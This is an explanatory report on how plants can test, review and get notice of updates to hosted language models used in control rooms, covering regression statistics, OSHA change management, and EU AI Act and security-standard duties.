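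Predicting which cases will flip would save engineers work. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's, but none worked across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old version. In three trials, the better signal in each identified between 29 and 40 percent of the negative flips. Accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, by 1.8 points, because the old version also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. A plant could not use this method once the old version was retired, and most of the signals require access to the model's internal values, which hosted services rarely provide.

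*RAGFlip* (2026) examines negative flips (correct answers that become wrong after an update) that occur when only the retrieval software changes. If a supplier improves the search through a plant's manuals, the assistant therefore needs the same tests as after a change of model.

### Deciding whether the new version may go in

*Test Before You Deploy*, a 2026 framework by Chishti and colleagues, describes how a company that uses a model can decide from test results whether to accept an update. The company first writes production contracts, which are measurable rules for acceptable behaviour. It then sorts its test cases into risk categories and scores each category separately. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contracts. If any category misses its threshold, the gate blocks the update and triggers a review.

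For the reactor, a contract might require acceptable answers to at least 95 percent of routine alarms, setpoints in degrees Celsius every time, and no dangerous advice in any recorded emergency. A better score on routine alarms could not make up for a failure in an emergency. Abbas and colleagues treat severe harms similarly, setting a maximum probability for them instead of a penalty that other benefits could offset. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no experiment.

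Chishti and colleagues tested their approach only in a small exploratory trial. They entered 25 programming prompts by hand into the public web interface for seven Claude models, running each three to five times. Grouping the prompts into categories was useful because it separated database and login functions, which were stable across models, from tasks with structured output, which changed more. On one prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the requested file, but Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty one.

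The trial shows that sorting cases by risk can reveal problems an average would hide, but not that a gate would correctly accept or reject a real update, especially in a plant. The researchers set their thresholds by intuition, and five runs of a prompt are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if all five are correct, the prompt's true failure rate could be as high as 45 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

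Bhardwaj addresses this weakness with a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to justify a pass or a fail. This is valuable for a plant, provided that an inconclusive result keeps the old version in place. The tests could be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, so 50 scenarios need 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 for each run of a complex agent, one round of tests would cost $25,000 to $75,000. But Bhardwaj's own experiments, 7,605 runs on five models, cost $227 in total, or about three cents a run. A reactor assistant that answers one question at a time probably costs closer to three cents a run. Sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, cut the number of runs by 78 percent.

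### How many cases are enough

Rare failures require large samples. Suppose the old version gives unacceptable advice in 1 percent of cases and the new one in 3 percent. The number of cases needed per version to detect the difference is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 0.01 and 0.03. The value 1.96 limits false positives to 5 percent in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size. The result is about 765 cases per version. With only the reactor's 200 recorded alarms, the chance of detecting a tripling of the failure rate would be roughly 30 percent.

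The formula assumes a separate sample for each version. Running both versions on the same cases can reduce the number needed, because cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the new version repeats all the old one's mistakes and adds its own, about 390 cases are enough. If the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, the number hardly changes.

A plant may care more about whether the new version is good enough than about how it compares with the old one. If a model fails each trial with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Showing with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 5 percent.

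| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence while allowing one failure, the plant needs 473 trials. The engineers have to choose that plan in advance, because adding trials whenever a failure occurs invalidates the 95 percent figure. The 299-trial test, which allows no failures, can also reject a good model. A model that fails only once in 1,000 cases has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

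These numbers apply to independent cases drawn from the situations that will arise at the plant. Running ten recorded emergencies 30 times each gives 300 results, which are good evidence of how the model handles those ten but weak evidence of how it would handle another. Most plants have few real emergencies on record, which is the main reason to use a simulator.

### Simulation, parallel running and staged release

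The remaining steps come from ordinary engineering practice, and none of the studies above tried them on a working plant.

Replaying recorded cases is a limited test because the recordings don't react to the model's advice. The updated model that made the reactor's product oscillate would pass a replay, since each of its recommendations looks reasonable alone. In a simulator, the advice changes the next measurement. Without limits on the setpoint, the swings would grow about tenfold in two simulated days, and an engineer would almost certainly notice them. A simulator can also produce hundreds of emergencies with different starting temperatures, faulty sensors and delayed responses.

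In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of their earlier work on software testing, Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The limit is now confidence in the test equipment and in the rules for deciding whether an answer is correct. If the simulator underestimates how fast the reaction heats up, the tests will not reveal the same error in the model. Engineers can check the simulator by feeding it the events of a past upset and comparing its temperatures with the recorded ones.

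The test service can also differ from the live one. At one utility, an antivirus fault did not show up on the test servers. The supplier should therefore test through the same host, region and API version as the plant, including at busy times.

In parallel running, the new version receives the live data and makes recommendations, but the software only records them while the old version continues to advise the operators. At one recommendation an hour, 30 days produce 720 recommendations, made with the current raw material and with sensor faults that nobody thought to simulate. Engineers can first review the cases where the two versions disagree. Operators shouldn't see both sets of advice, because they might start choosing between them and let the new version influence their decisions before anyone has approved it.

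Parallel running doesn't show how the process would respond to the new version's advice, because the process follows the old version's. Thirty days is also too short to capture rare upsets, and even a month of parallel running at ten plants would probably miss them.

Staged release gives the new version authority gradually. It might begin on one reactor during day shifts, with a process engineer present and the setpoint limited to between 79 and 81 °C instead of 75 to 82 °C. If the results meet criteria the engineers set beforehand, the plant can widen the limits, add night shifts and move on to other reactors. The old version has to remain available throughout so the plant can go back to it.

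The timetable is tight if, for instance, the plant gets only Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days. Two weeks of replays, one week of simulation and 30 days of parallel running would take 51 days, leaving nine for the staged release. A plant that starts testing only when the retirement notice arrives will probably have to cut something short, so it is safer to start when the successor comes out.

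### Whether the evidence starts again with every update

A new version may pass every test and run for months without giving dangerous advice. Two classic papers from 1993 set out the limits on how much this proves and how much of it still applies after the next update. Both concern conventional software, but their arguments require only a system that sometimes fails, so they also apply to language models.

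Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, which may be required to have a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. To observe one failure, testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

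Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free record says about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, they derived:

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the time already completed without a failure. After any clean period, the chance of another equally long one is therefore 50 percent. If the reactor's assistant has run for 30 days without dangerous advice, the chance that it will do so for another year is under 8 percent on this evidence alone.

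Littlewood and Strigini also explain why a system's past reliability may no longer count as evidence after a change. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Their argument applies more strongly to a new model snapshot, which may differ from the old one in every weight. In the earlier Azure example, 11 months without a failure would justify even odds of another 11 months without one, but Microsoft would retire the model after the first 11.

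IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its highest safety level, but says that extreme reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. An advisory assistant is not normally a safety function under this standard, but the same reasoning about evidence applies.

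A plant can tolerate a less reliable model than an aircraft can, because a separate safety system protects the plant if the model gives dangerous advice. The owner could aim to show that the model does so less than once in ten years, the rate of upsets used in the earlier accident calculation.

The other advantage is that the process is slow. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that their argument has an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than they operate. At one recommendation an hour, a model makes 87,600 recommendations in ten years. Showing with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below one in 87,600 takes about 262,000 trials without a failure. These would take 30 years in live operation, but a test program could run them in about a month at ten seconds per answer, and they would cost around $8,000 at three cents per answer.

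This is feasible, but it has two requirements that are hard to meet just by spending more money. Written rules or the simulator have to check the 262,000 answers, since no engineer could read them all. The simulated situations also have to occur about as often as they do in the plant, or the resulting rate will apply to the simulator rather than the plant. Butler and Finelli were cautious about the exception because slow systems usually need more time per input and checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

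The main reply to the restart argument is that engineers rarely begin from complete ignorance. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, address the same problem in self-driving cars, whose software changes constantly. Repeating a large road-test programme for each version seems unaffordable, so they study how safe operation before a change can support claims about the car after it.

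Before adopting a new model, engineers need a justified belief that it is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the old version has run for 11 months without dangerous advice, and would have a 50 percent chance of another 11 such months if left unchanged. If the engineers are 90 percent sure that the new version is at least as safe, its chance is at least about 45 percent (0.9 × 0.5). If they are only 30 percent sure, that lower bound falls to 15 percent. The old record still helps, but how much depends on how sure the engineers are.

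A provider's good reputation is weak evidence that its next update will pass the plant's regression tests. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded in all of its n past uses, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten successive updates have passed the plant's tests, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that the next one will fail. The formula assumes that the updates are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software products. A record of ten minor revisions that passed is therefore little evidence that a model with a new architecture will pass.

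Evidence about the particular change is better. If the provider has patched only the serving software and left the weights unchanged, and a large replay shows no new dangerous answers, the engineers can reasonably carry over most of the old record. They can carry over much less of it to a new generation of model. Even in upgrades that raised average performance, answers to 4 to 8 percent of questions became reliably worse, so the engineers cannot assume that the new model handles every situation at least as well. They would need to show, mostly with simulated emergencies, that its overall rate of dangerous advice is no higher before they could count the old version's clean months as evidence for the new one.

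## The plant owner's duty to review changes

Plants formally review deliberate changes through a process called management of change, which is the natural place to decide whether a tested new version of a model may go into use. American law requires these reviews at sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The plant owner is responsible for the review but may not know that a hosted model has changed.

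The procedure exists because minor modifications have destroyed plants. Clarke (2019), in *Common Failures in Management of Change*, describes the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, as the most notable of many large losses from uncontrolled changes. Workers had bypassed a damaged reactor with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed, and 28 people died when the pipe failed.

### What the American rule requires

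The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, which was in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. The rule covers processes that contain a listed chemical above a set quantity, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. It therefore does not cover many power stations. Suppose the example reactor holds enough flammable solvent to be covered.

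The owner must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. These written procedures must address five matters before any change. The right-hand column shows how each matter applies to a new version of the reactor's assistant.

| What the owner must address | Question about the new version |
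|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why replace the old version, and what did the tests show? |
| Impact on safety and health | Could its advice cause more upsets? |
| Changes to operating procedures | Do operators need new instructions for using it? |
| Time period | Is this a 30-day trial or a permanent replacement? |
| Authorization | Who has to sign? |

Before the changed part of the process starts up, the owner must inform and train the operators, as well as any maintenance workers and contractors whose tasks the change affects. The owner must also correct any safety information or operating procedure that the change makes outdated.

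An owner must review a change even if it looks harmless. OSHA's *VPP Application Supplement for Sites Subject to the Process Safety Management Standard*, guidance for a voluntary safety programme, calls the requirement "prospective" and applies it whether or not the change turns out to affect safety.

The only general exemption is for a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. In its 2024 enforcement directive (available from the Alaska Department of Labor), which replaced one from 1994 (AIHA, 2024), OSHA gives the example of a gasket. A new gasket that meets the original specification needs no review, but one of a different material, composition, shape, size or design does.

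### The case that a silent update breaks the rule

None of these OSHA documents concerns an AI model, so applying the rule to one takes an argument:

1. A model that shapes setpoints is part of the process technology, which the rule covers.
2. New weights meet no written design specification, so an update is not a replacement in kind.
3. The owner must therefore review the update before it takes effect.
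4. Nobody can review a change in advance without knowing about it.
5. A silent update therefore makes compliance impossible.

A model update fits the term "equipment" better than "technology". The information that the rule requires owners to keep about process technology includes the chemistry, the maximum inventory and the safe limits for temperature and pressure, but not software. The rule's maintenance provisions for equipment cover controls, including sensors, alarms and interlocks, and a non-binding appendix lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes. In the 2024 directive, OSHA treats ordinary process control systems, programmable logic controllers and safety instrumented systems as covered if they can affect the process. A model that writes setpoints into the DCS acts as a control system, and a new version of it closely resembles a revised computer program.

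The model probably isn't exempt from the rule just because it runs in a distant data centre. Fairfax (2009), in *Management of Organizational Change*, told OSHA's regional administrators that budget cuts, mergers and staffing decisions call for review if they lead to changes in a covered process. For example, if head office cuts the maintenance budget, a plant might have to change its inspection procedure and check equipment less often. The parallel is imperfect, because after a silent update the owner could say that no equipment or procedure on site had changed. That argument is unconvincing if the new version chooses different temperatures for the reactor.

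The point about specifications is sound for most updates. A gasket has a drawing and a list of acceptable materials, but nobody writes a specification for the billions of weights in a language model, so an exemption for replacements that satisfy a specification can't apply. The exemption might apply if an engineer copied the same weights file to an identical spare server inside the plant and confirmed that the hash matched.

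The final step is too strong. An owner cannot review a silent update in time, but can avoid that situation by running the model on site, getting the provider to promise notice or keeping the model away from covered equipment. Connecting the model was also a change that needed a review. An owner who connected an alias to the DCS without asking how later versions would arrive reviewed that change poorly, whatever the provider did afterwards.

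Enforcement would also be uncertain. Fairfax told inspectors to consider a citation when an employer "has made a change", or is making one, without the required procedures. An owner unaware of the update could reply that the provider made it. OSHA generally also has to show that the employer knew of the violation or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. An owner's claim not to have known would be weak if the plant used an alias whose documentation warns that the model will change, and stronger if the provider made an undisclosed change beneath a pinned snapshot.

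Providers change the software that runs a pinned model without telling customers, so a strict reading of the duty to review changes would exclude nearly every hosted model from the control work it covers. A milder reading would exempt patches that do not change the model's outputs, but the owner would usually have to take the provider's word that the outputs are unchanged.

### Does advice count?

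A plant owner might object that the rule does not cover a model that only advises. OSHA's appendix partly supports this, because it lets operators adjust the process within established limits. If those limits are 75 and 82 °C, lowering the reactor's setpoint from 80 to 78 °C needs no review, whether the operator, a colleague or a language model suggested it.

This settles the status of each recommendation, but the program that produces them may still count as equipment under the rule. An assistant that answers questions about carbon emissions, as ABB's Genix Copilot does, is very probably outside the rule. One that forecasts overheating ten minutes ahead works much like an alarm, which the rule lists among the controls it covers.

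A model update can also change how operators carry out a written procedure, for example one that tells them to consult the assistant before they cut the steam. An owner could keep updates from affecting the procedures by leaving the assistant out of them, but operators might rely on it just as much, and the review would then miss its influence on the process.

A model update still needs review when a person makes the final decision. Most alarms also only prompt an operator to act, yet OSHA's appendix includes changes in alarms among the changes to equipment, since an operator who gets the wrong warning may do the wrong thing. Human approval does reduce the risk if operators examine the advice properly, which is a good reason to shorten the review but not to skip it.

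### Could an owner specify the model's behaviour?

The most serious objection is that an owner could write a design specification for what the model does instead of what it contains. For the reactor, it might require:

- setpoints in degrees Celsius, between 75 and 82;
- a correction of 0.4 to 0.8 °C for each percentage point of error in the unreacted share;
- an answer within ten seconds;
- no dangerous advice in 299 simulated emergencies.

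Any version that passed would satisfy the specification and so, arguably, count as a replacement in kind. The rule does not prescribe what a design specification must contain, and plants have long reasoned this way about hardware. SAFTENG's *Replacement in Kind… is it really?* reports that the industry has treated a valve as a replacement in kind if its materials and its ratings, such as pressure and temperature, match the old one's, but challenges even that practice.

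This reasoning is riskier for a language model than for a valve. Pressure and temperature ratings are a good guide to how a valve will perform, but a model can pass every test and still mishandle a situation the tests didn't cover. OSHA's gasket example also counts against this reasoning, because a change of material triggers a review even if the new gasket seals equally well.

A behavioural specification would not help with a silent update, because the plant can't know that the new version meets the specification until somebody tests it, and testing requires notice. OSHA (2006) told a consultant that a plant need not prove to an inspector that a part was a replacement in kind, but must keep its equipment information current, including information on replacement parts. If the model counts as equipment, its owner can't keep that information current without knowing which version is running.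 A specification could therefore shorten the review of announced updates, but it would not make unannounced ones acceptable.

A better option for some uses is to review the limits around the model. The owner would assume that the model could choose any setpoint between 75 and 82 °C and change it by up to 0.5 °C an hour, in whatever sequence does most harm. If engineers can show that the reactor stays safe under that assumption, the review remains valid after a model update. OSHA's interpretations don't address this approach, though operators already have similar freedom within established limits.

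The limits have to account for slow damage as well as immediate danger. Clarke describes furnace tubes that wear out much sooner when they run even slightly above the recommended temperature, although the process seems safe at the time. Limits also do not work for open-ended advice, such as which valve to open during a gas leak, because the control system cannot restrict written advice to a numerical range.

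### Rules for safety systems, grids and medicines

Other rules that bind plant owners differ mainly in which equipment they cover.

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. Its second edition, from 2016, requires owners to analyse how a proposed modification would affect safety and to authorise it before anyone makes it. This applies to every change to the safety system's program. OSHA doesn't require plants to have such a system, but a covered plant that uses one must follow recognised good engineering practice. OSHA's 2024 directive accepts an earlier American standard for the same equipment as an example of that practice.

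A hosted model that advises operators or chooses setpoints is not part of the safety system, so these provisions don't directly cover its updates. Those updates can still undermine the owner's calculations. Under the standard, owners are expected to compare how often the process needs the safety system with the rate assumed in the design. If an update causes ten times as many upsets, this comparison should eventually reveal the problem, but only after the upsets have happened.

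The North American grid has a mandatory standard on configuration changes, CIP-010, whose fourth version took effect in October 2022. For their more important control systems, utilities must keep a baseline of the installed software, including version numbers and security patches. They must authorise and document any change from that baseline and check its effect on security controls. For the most critical systems, they must also test changes before making them, where technically feasible.

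A model file on a control-centre server would probably belong in that baseline, so the utility would have to document each new version its staff installed. A hosted model is not installed there, so the provider could replace it without changing any entry in the baseline. The utility might not have to document that update, and could miss it while complying fully with the standard.

For medicines, the European Union has instead proposed restricting the kinds of model manufacturers use. Draft Annex 22 would add AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the draft said manufacturers should not use dynamic, adaptive or probabilistic models, such as large language models, in critical applications. A dynamic or adaptive model keeps learning during use, so a test shows only how it behaved at the time. A probabilistic model can answer the same question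 in different ways. The draft would therefore have ruled out a hosted language model for critical work even if its provider never updated it. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that the draft left non-critical uses open.

A pinned snapshot does not learn from a plant's requests, so it is not dynamic in this sense. An alias is harder to classify. The model behind it may be fixed on any given day, but if the provider replaces it every two months, the manufacturer's test results stop being valid, just as they would if the model retrained itself.

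The ban on language models may not remain in the final annex. GMP Publishing reports that many respondents to the consultation, which ended in October 2025, preferred an approach based on risk and intended use. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reconsidering the ban and scheduled a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July 2026. Under its work plan, the agency aims to deliver a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year, according to the software vendor Scilife. On 17 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still called the annex a draft. The final version would also be guidance, because the binding duties come from EU legislation (IntuitionLabs, 2026).

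### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which sorts AI uses by plant level, is also the most specific official advice on managing AI in control systems. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it, and it is voluntary.

The agencies advise owners to test an AI system first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic equipment that is not in production, and finally in the live plant. In operation, owners should keep an inventory of AI components and whatever depends on them. The logs should record the AI's decisions under its own identity, separate from those of human users and other machines. In the reactor, such a log would show whether the operator or the model lowered the setpoint at 03:00.

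The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance which results would trigger the switch, and their safety and incident procedures should include ways to bypass or replace the AI. Operators also need to practise running the plant without AI, because relying on it heavily can erode their manual skills.

The agencies are unusually firm that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information. They use "safety" to refer to physical harm to people or property.

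This warning clearly applies to giving a language model control of the reactor's steam shut-off. It is less clear whether it applies to an assistant that advises an operator to cut the steam. The operator formally makes that decision, but has two minutes to act and no time to check the reasoning, so the model may effectively have made it. A cautious owner would apply the warning to such advice too. Choosing between 79 and 80 °C to save energy is normally not a safety decision, if engineers have shown that both temperatures are safe.

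For passive AI systems, the guidance suggests putting the system's recommendations through the plant's existing change management process, so that people decide what to do with them. It does not suggest the same for new versions of the model. A plant could therefore follow the suggestion by carefully reviewing each recommendation without ever reviewing a model update.

### Scaling the review

If every change to every model needed a full hazard study, the review system would soon collapse. Clarke has seen plants demand such studies for all changes and build up huge backlogs, after which staff made small changes without review. He has also seen systems that were too easy to use, with hundreds or thousands of open requests, many of which nobody meant to carry out.

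American law allows shorter reviews. OSHA (1996) explained that the rule does not specifically require a new hazard analysis for a modified facility, although the owner must consider how the change affects earlier analyses. According to the rule's appendix, a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough if the change's impact is minor and well understood. A complex change may call for a hazard evaluation and approval by the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

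Clarke finds that a points system often works better than a fixed list for deciding which study each change needs. For AI models, a plant could, for example, multiply a score for the model's role by a score for the type of change.

| Model's role | Patch to serving software (1) | New system prompt or documents (2) | New snapshot (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers routine questions from manuals (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
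| Advises on the live process (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Writes setpoints (5) | 5 | 10 | 15 |

For a change that scores up to 3 points, an authorised engineer completes a checklist. For 4 to 9 points, a small team replays recorded cases and reviews the differences. For 10 or more, the plant carries out a full hazard study, including tests on a simulator.

Suppose a site has six assistants that answer questions from manuals, three that advise on the process and one that writes setpoints. Each assistant receives one new snapshot, two changes of prompt or documents and four patches a year, which makes 70 changes across the site. If a full study takes ten person-days, a full study of every change would take 700. Under the points system, the site needs 54 checklists, 13 team reviews and 3 full studies. If a checklist takes a quarter of a person-day and a team review takes two, the total is about 70 person-days.

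The scores should be a starting point. An assistant that operators consult about venting toxic gas belongs in the second row, even if it only quotes manuals. If a replay after a patch shows that the assistant's emergency advice has changed, the team should order a full study regardless of the score. For a hosted model, the plant owner may not hear about patches, so a daily replay would have to replace the checklist.

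If a replay reveals an unexpected update, the plant can handle it through its procedure for emergency changes. Clarke recommends defining in advance who may approve such changes at night or at weekends, and returning to the normal approval process, usually within 24 hours. The shift supervisor could switch the reactor to its tested fallback, and engineers could review the new version the next day. A temporary fallback also needs a time limit. Clarke gives 30 days as a typical limit and regards anything in place for three months as permanent.

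The amount of review also depends on how much authority the owner gives the model. In this example, the model that writes setpoints takes 38 person-days of review a year, while each advisory model takes 7. An owner who can't spare the extra 31 days could limit the model to advice.

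## The supplier's duty to give notice

A plant owner can review a model update in advance only if somebody announces it. The update may come from the model provider, the company that hosts the model or the automation supplier, and each has different duties. The closest thing to a legal duty of notice in force in December 2026 is a European rule requiring model providers to keep their documentation up to date.

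### What a plant needs to know

A useful notice answers five questions. The entries below are invented for the example reactor.

| Question | Entry in the notice |
|---|---|
| What changed? | The assistant's model moves from snapshot A to snapshot B. The host, system prompt and document search stay the same. |
| When? | 1 March at 08:00 UTC, for all customers at once |
| What effect did tests find? | Of 1,000 test cases, 32 improved and 30 got worse. The attached list starts with the most dangerous of the 30. |
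| How can the plant stay on the old version? | Set the version field to A before 1 March. |
| For how long? | Until 30 September, when the provider retires A |

For a patch to the serving software, the date, the component and the result of a replay would usually be enough.

The supplier should provide access to the new version with the notice, because it cannot run the plant's own cases. Suppose the provider gives 60 days' notice and the supplier spends the first 30 testing B before it tells anyone. The owner then has 30 days for the replays, simulation and parallel running that took 51 days in the earlier timetable. To leave 51 days, the supplier would have to give the plant a testable version by day 9.

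### What European law requires of model providers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, since August 2025. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires them to write documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems, keep it up to date and make it available. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. The automation supplier is therefore entitled to the documentation, but the plant owner is not.

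The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, licence and training data. The list does not include the date on which an alias will switch to a new snapshot, a retirement date or a comparison with the previous version. A provider could replace a model without warning customers, correct the documentation the same day and reasonably call it up to date.

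Providers can sign the EU's code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to updating the documentation for new versions of the same model. They also promise to keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market, which could help someone investigating an old incident. According to the code's *Model Documentation Form*, they should give downstream companies the information intended for them without waiting for a request. These commitments improve the record of what changed, but they set no period of advance notice.

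Another gap arises if the supplier fine-tunes the model. A small modification does not make the supplier the provider of a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who must then ensure that the modified model complies. It is therefore possible that nobody updates the model's documentation.

### When an assistant counts as high-risk

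The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them. A control-room assistant could become high-risk in two ways.

The first is as a safety component in critical infrastructure, where the Act's rules apply from 2 December 2027. The Act's list covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not include chemical plants or refineries, so the example reactor falls outside this category even if its contents are dangerous. The second is as a safety component of a product that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU product laws, such as those on pressure equipment. The Act's rules for this category apply from 2 August 2028.

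The 2026 amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only assist users or optimise performance do not qualify, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. At a waterworks, an assistant that looks up pump manuals would probably be exempt, while one that sets the chlorine dose would not. An assistant that only recommends the dose is harder to classify. A supplier can argue that the operator is there to catch a bad recommendation, but that argument is weak if operators accept nearly every recommendation.

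The automation supplier of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or service for that system. Under the amended Article 25(4), this agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the automation supplier needs to comply with the Act. The provision does not mention updates, so the parties must decide whether the agreement covers them.

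Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that the supplier should give notice. Schnurr distinguishes information a company sends unprompted from information a customer has to request. Updates belong in the first group, because a customer who doesn't know a model has changed has no reason to ask. Schnurr's list of what upstream companies may need to share includes patches, known triggers of poor performance, and how much performance varies over time.

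Schnurr would also exempt companies from these duties if their terms clearly rule out high-risk uses, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. This would protect a small software firm from unwanted obligations, but a large model provider could use the same clause to leave a waterworks without a right to information. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. Its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the series support or input, though CERRE says they are not responsible for the contents.

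The amendment removed machinery, such as compressors and centrifuges, from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and required the Commission to write equivalent safety rules into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The new rules must reflect several of the AI Act's provisions, including those on risk management, quality management and incident reporting, but Article 25 is not among them. Unless the Commission adds a similar provision, a manufacturer of AI-controlled compressors will have no statutory right to an agreement with the company that supplies the model.

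### When an update makes a system legally new

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and replacing a language model is at least as likely to affect it.

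However, a supplier can avoid a new assessment by planning for the change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses a recruitment system whose accuracy changes significantly when the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on which future changes the first assessment covered. Suppliers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. A waterworks should be wary of an assessment that covers "periodic replacement of the language model" without stating which tests each replacement must pass.

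Even a well-planned update can cause problems in other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate surgical risk and passes the result to two others, which advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but its scores no longer match the ones used to validate the other two. None of the three has legally undergone a substantial modification, yet the alarms may work less well. The same could happen in a plant if a forecasting model feeds an assistant from a different supplier, so the notice should reach everyone whose system uses the model's output.

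The definition also matters for older products. A supplier that puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling that type without complying until it significantly changes the design. This gives suppliers a reason to leave an old model in place, which helps stability, but also a reason to describe a new model as a minor revision.

A substantial modification triggers an assessment by the supplier. The plant owner may learn about the modification from new paperwork, but the definition does not entitle the owner to advance notice. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has a similar definition based on new hazards and increased risk, and it does not entitle the owner to advance notice either.

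### Rules for security updates

Cybersecurity rules come closer to what a plant needs, but only for security updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including much industrial software, and its main duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must then provide security updates and tell users what to do. They must also keep these updates separate from functional changes where technically feasible. The Act generally favours automatic security updates, but its recitals make an exception for industrial environments where they could interfere with operations.

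The Act's definition of a substantial modification resembles the AI Act's. CERRE describes draft Commission guidance under which a software update is assessed by whether it opens a new route for attackers or changes the likelihood or impact of a known attack. An update that makes the reactor assistant recommend 76 °C instead of 78 °C does neither. The Act also covers remote computing only if the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for its development, which probably excludes a language model that the supplier rents from another company.

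IEC 62443, the international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, has the most practical template. Part 4-1, from 2018, requires product suppliers to document each security update. The documentation must cover:

- the product versions to which the update applies;
- how to install it and verify the installation;
- its side effects, such as a restart;
- the risks of not installing it.

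Suppliers must also state whether their product is compatible with security updates to components it depends on, such as the operating system. Part 2-3, a technical report on patch management, describes a standard format for exchanging patch information, so that an owner's software can sort it automatically.

Much of this would easily apply to hosted models. A supplier could state that version 6 of its assistant works with snapshot B, just as it states that the product works with this month's Windows patch. But the standard covers security updates, and its instructions are written for owners who decide when to install them. The standard also binds a supplier only if a contract, a certification scheme or a law refers to it.

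### One update from provider to plant

Suppose a European waterworks uses an assistant that sets the chlorine dose. An automation supplier sells the assistant, which calls a model through a cloud host. In March 2028, after the high-risk rules have taken effect, the model provider replaces snapshot A with snapshot B and also changes the software that screens its answers.

| Step | What the law requires | Where the duty stops |
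|---|---|---|
| Provider to supplier | Up-to-date documentation of the model, and a written agreement on information and help | The law sets no notice period and does not clearly cover the screening software |
| Host to supplier | A written agreement, if the host's service is part of the system | The host may know little about the model's internal changes |
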